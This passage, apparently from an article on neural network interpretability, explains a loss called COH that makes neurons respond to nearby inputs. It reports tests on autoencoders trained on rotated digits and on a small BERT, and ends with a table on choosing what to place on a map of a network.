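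To see how it differs from ordinary sparsity, suppose three inputs are at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line. One neuron has activations (2, 2, 0) and another has (2, 0, 2). Both are active for two inputs, so a penalty on the total activity treats them the same. COH instead calculates how widely each neuron's inputs are spread:

1. Square the neuron's activations and divide them by their total to get a weight for each input. The weights are (½, ½, 0) for the first neuron and (½, 0, ½) for the second.
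2. Use the weights to find the average position, which is 0.5 for the first neuron and 5 for the second.
3. Take the weighted average of the squared distances from that position. This is 0.25 for the first neuron and 25 for the second.

The loss penalises the largest spreads, so it is lower for the first neuron. It also requires the neurons that are active for one input to resemble each other, and every input to have some neuron that describes it well. In the real method, an input's position is its list of activations in the same layer, so training moves the inputs as well as changing the neurons.

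Gaukstad and colleagues prove that the neurons and the inputs form similar shapes if these conditions hold closely enough and averaging doesn't stretch distances. For example, if the inputs form a ring, so do the neurons. A map of neurons and a map of inputs would then look much the same, and one could place each neuron at the centre of the inputs it responds to.

They tested this with autoencoders that compressed and reconstructed pictures of the digit 6 at different angles. With COH, every neuron was clearly tuned to one range of angles, compared with 63 per cent of neurons with a sparsity penalty and 44 per cent with neither. Reconstruction errors were similar.

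The results were less consistent for two digits, 3 and 7. In some runs each digit had its own ring, but in others both digits shared one, so the neurons distinguished angles but not digits. Adding a sparsity penalty kept the digits apart, and 92 per cent of neurons then had more than three-quarters of their activity in response to one digit. But the reconstruction error rose from 0.009 to 0.014.

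Gaukstad and colleagues also trained a small version of BERT in which each of 2,000 words has a list of 256 non-negative numbers. For each of the 256 entries, they collected the ten words with the highest values and had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether the words belonged to one category. On average, about 88 entries passed. None passed in a version that required non-negative numbers but didn't use COH. The version with COH filled in missing words with 52.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.9 per cent for an ordinary version, and took about twice as long to train.

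They warn against relying too much on the language model's judgements, but a measure that didn't use them gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that many of the entries were nearly redundant. Of the 81 that passed in the first run, 11 were for numbers and 8 were for years. The test also didn't compare the method with a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't show which is better for language.

Like training on a grid, COH changes the network. These experiments also used small networks and applied the loss to only one layer. But COH addresses polysemantic neurons directly, which a new layout can't do.

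### Choosing what to place

The best choice is usually to place whatever the conclusion will be about:

| Purpose | What to place | What the map can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neurons to silence, remove or compare | Neurons | The separate roles of a polysemantic neuron |
| Finding which inputs a layer treats alike | Inputs | Which neurons are responsible |
| Finding concepts spread over many neurons | Features, or groups of them | Activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct |

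Feature maps omit the variation that the autoencoder fails to explain, which can be substantial. Kendiukhov's autoencoders for Geneformer left between 15 and 23 per cent of the variation in each layer unexplained.

If the purpose isn't clear yet, a map of inputs is a good place to start, because it requires neither labels nor an autoencoder. It may reveal groups of inputs that nobody had thought to label, such as photographs with dark backgrounds. These groups can then be used to compute a neuron activation profile, preferably from new inputs.
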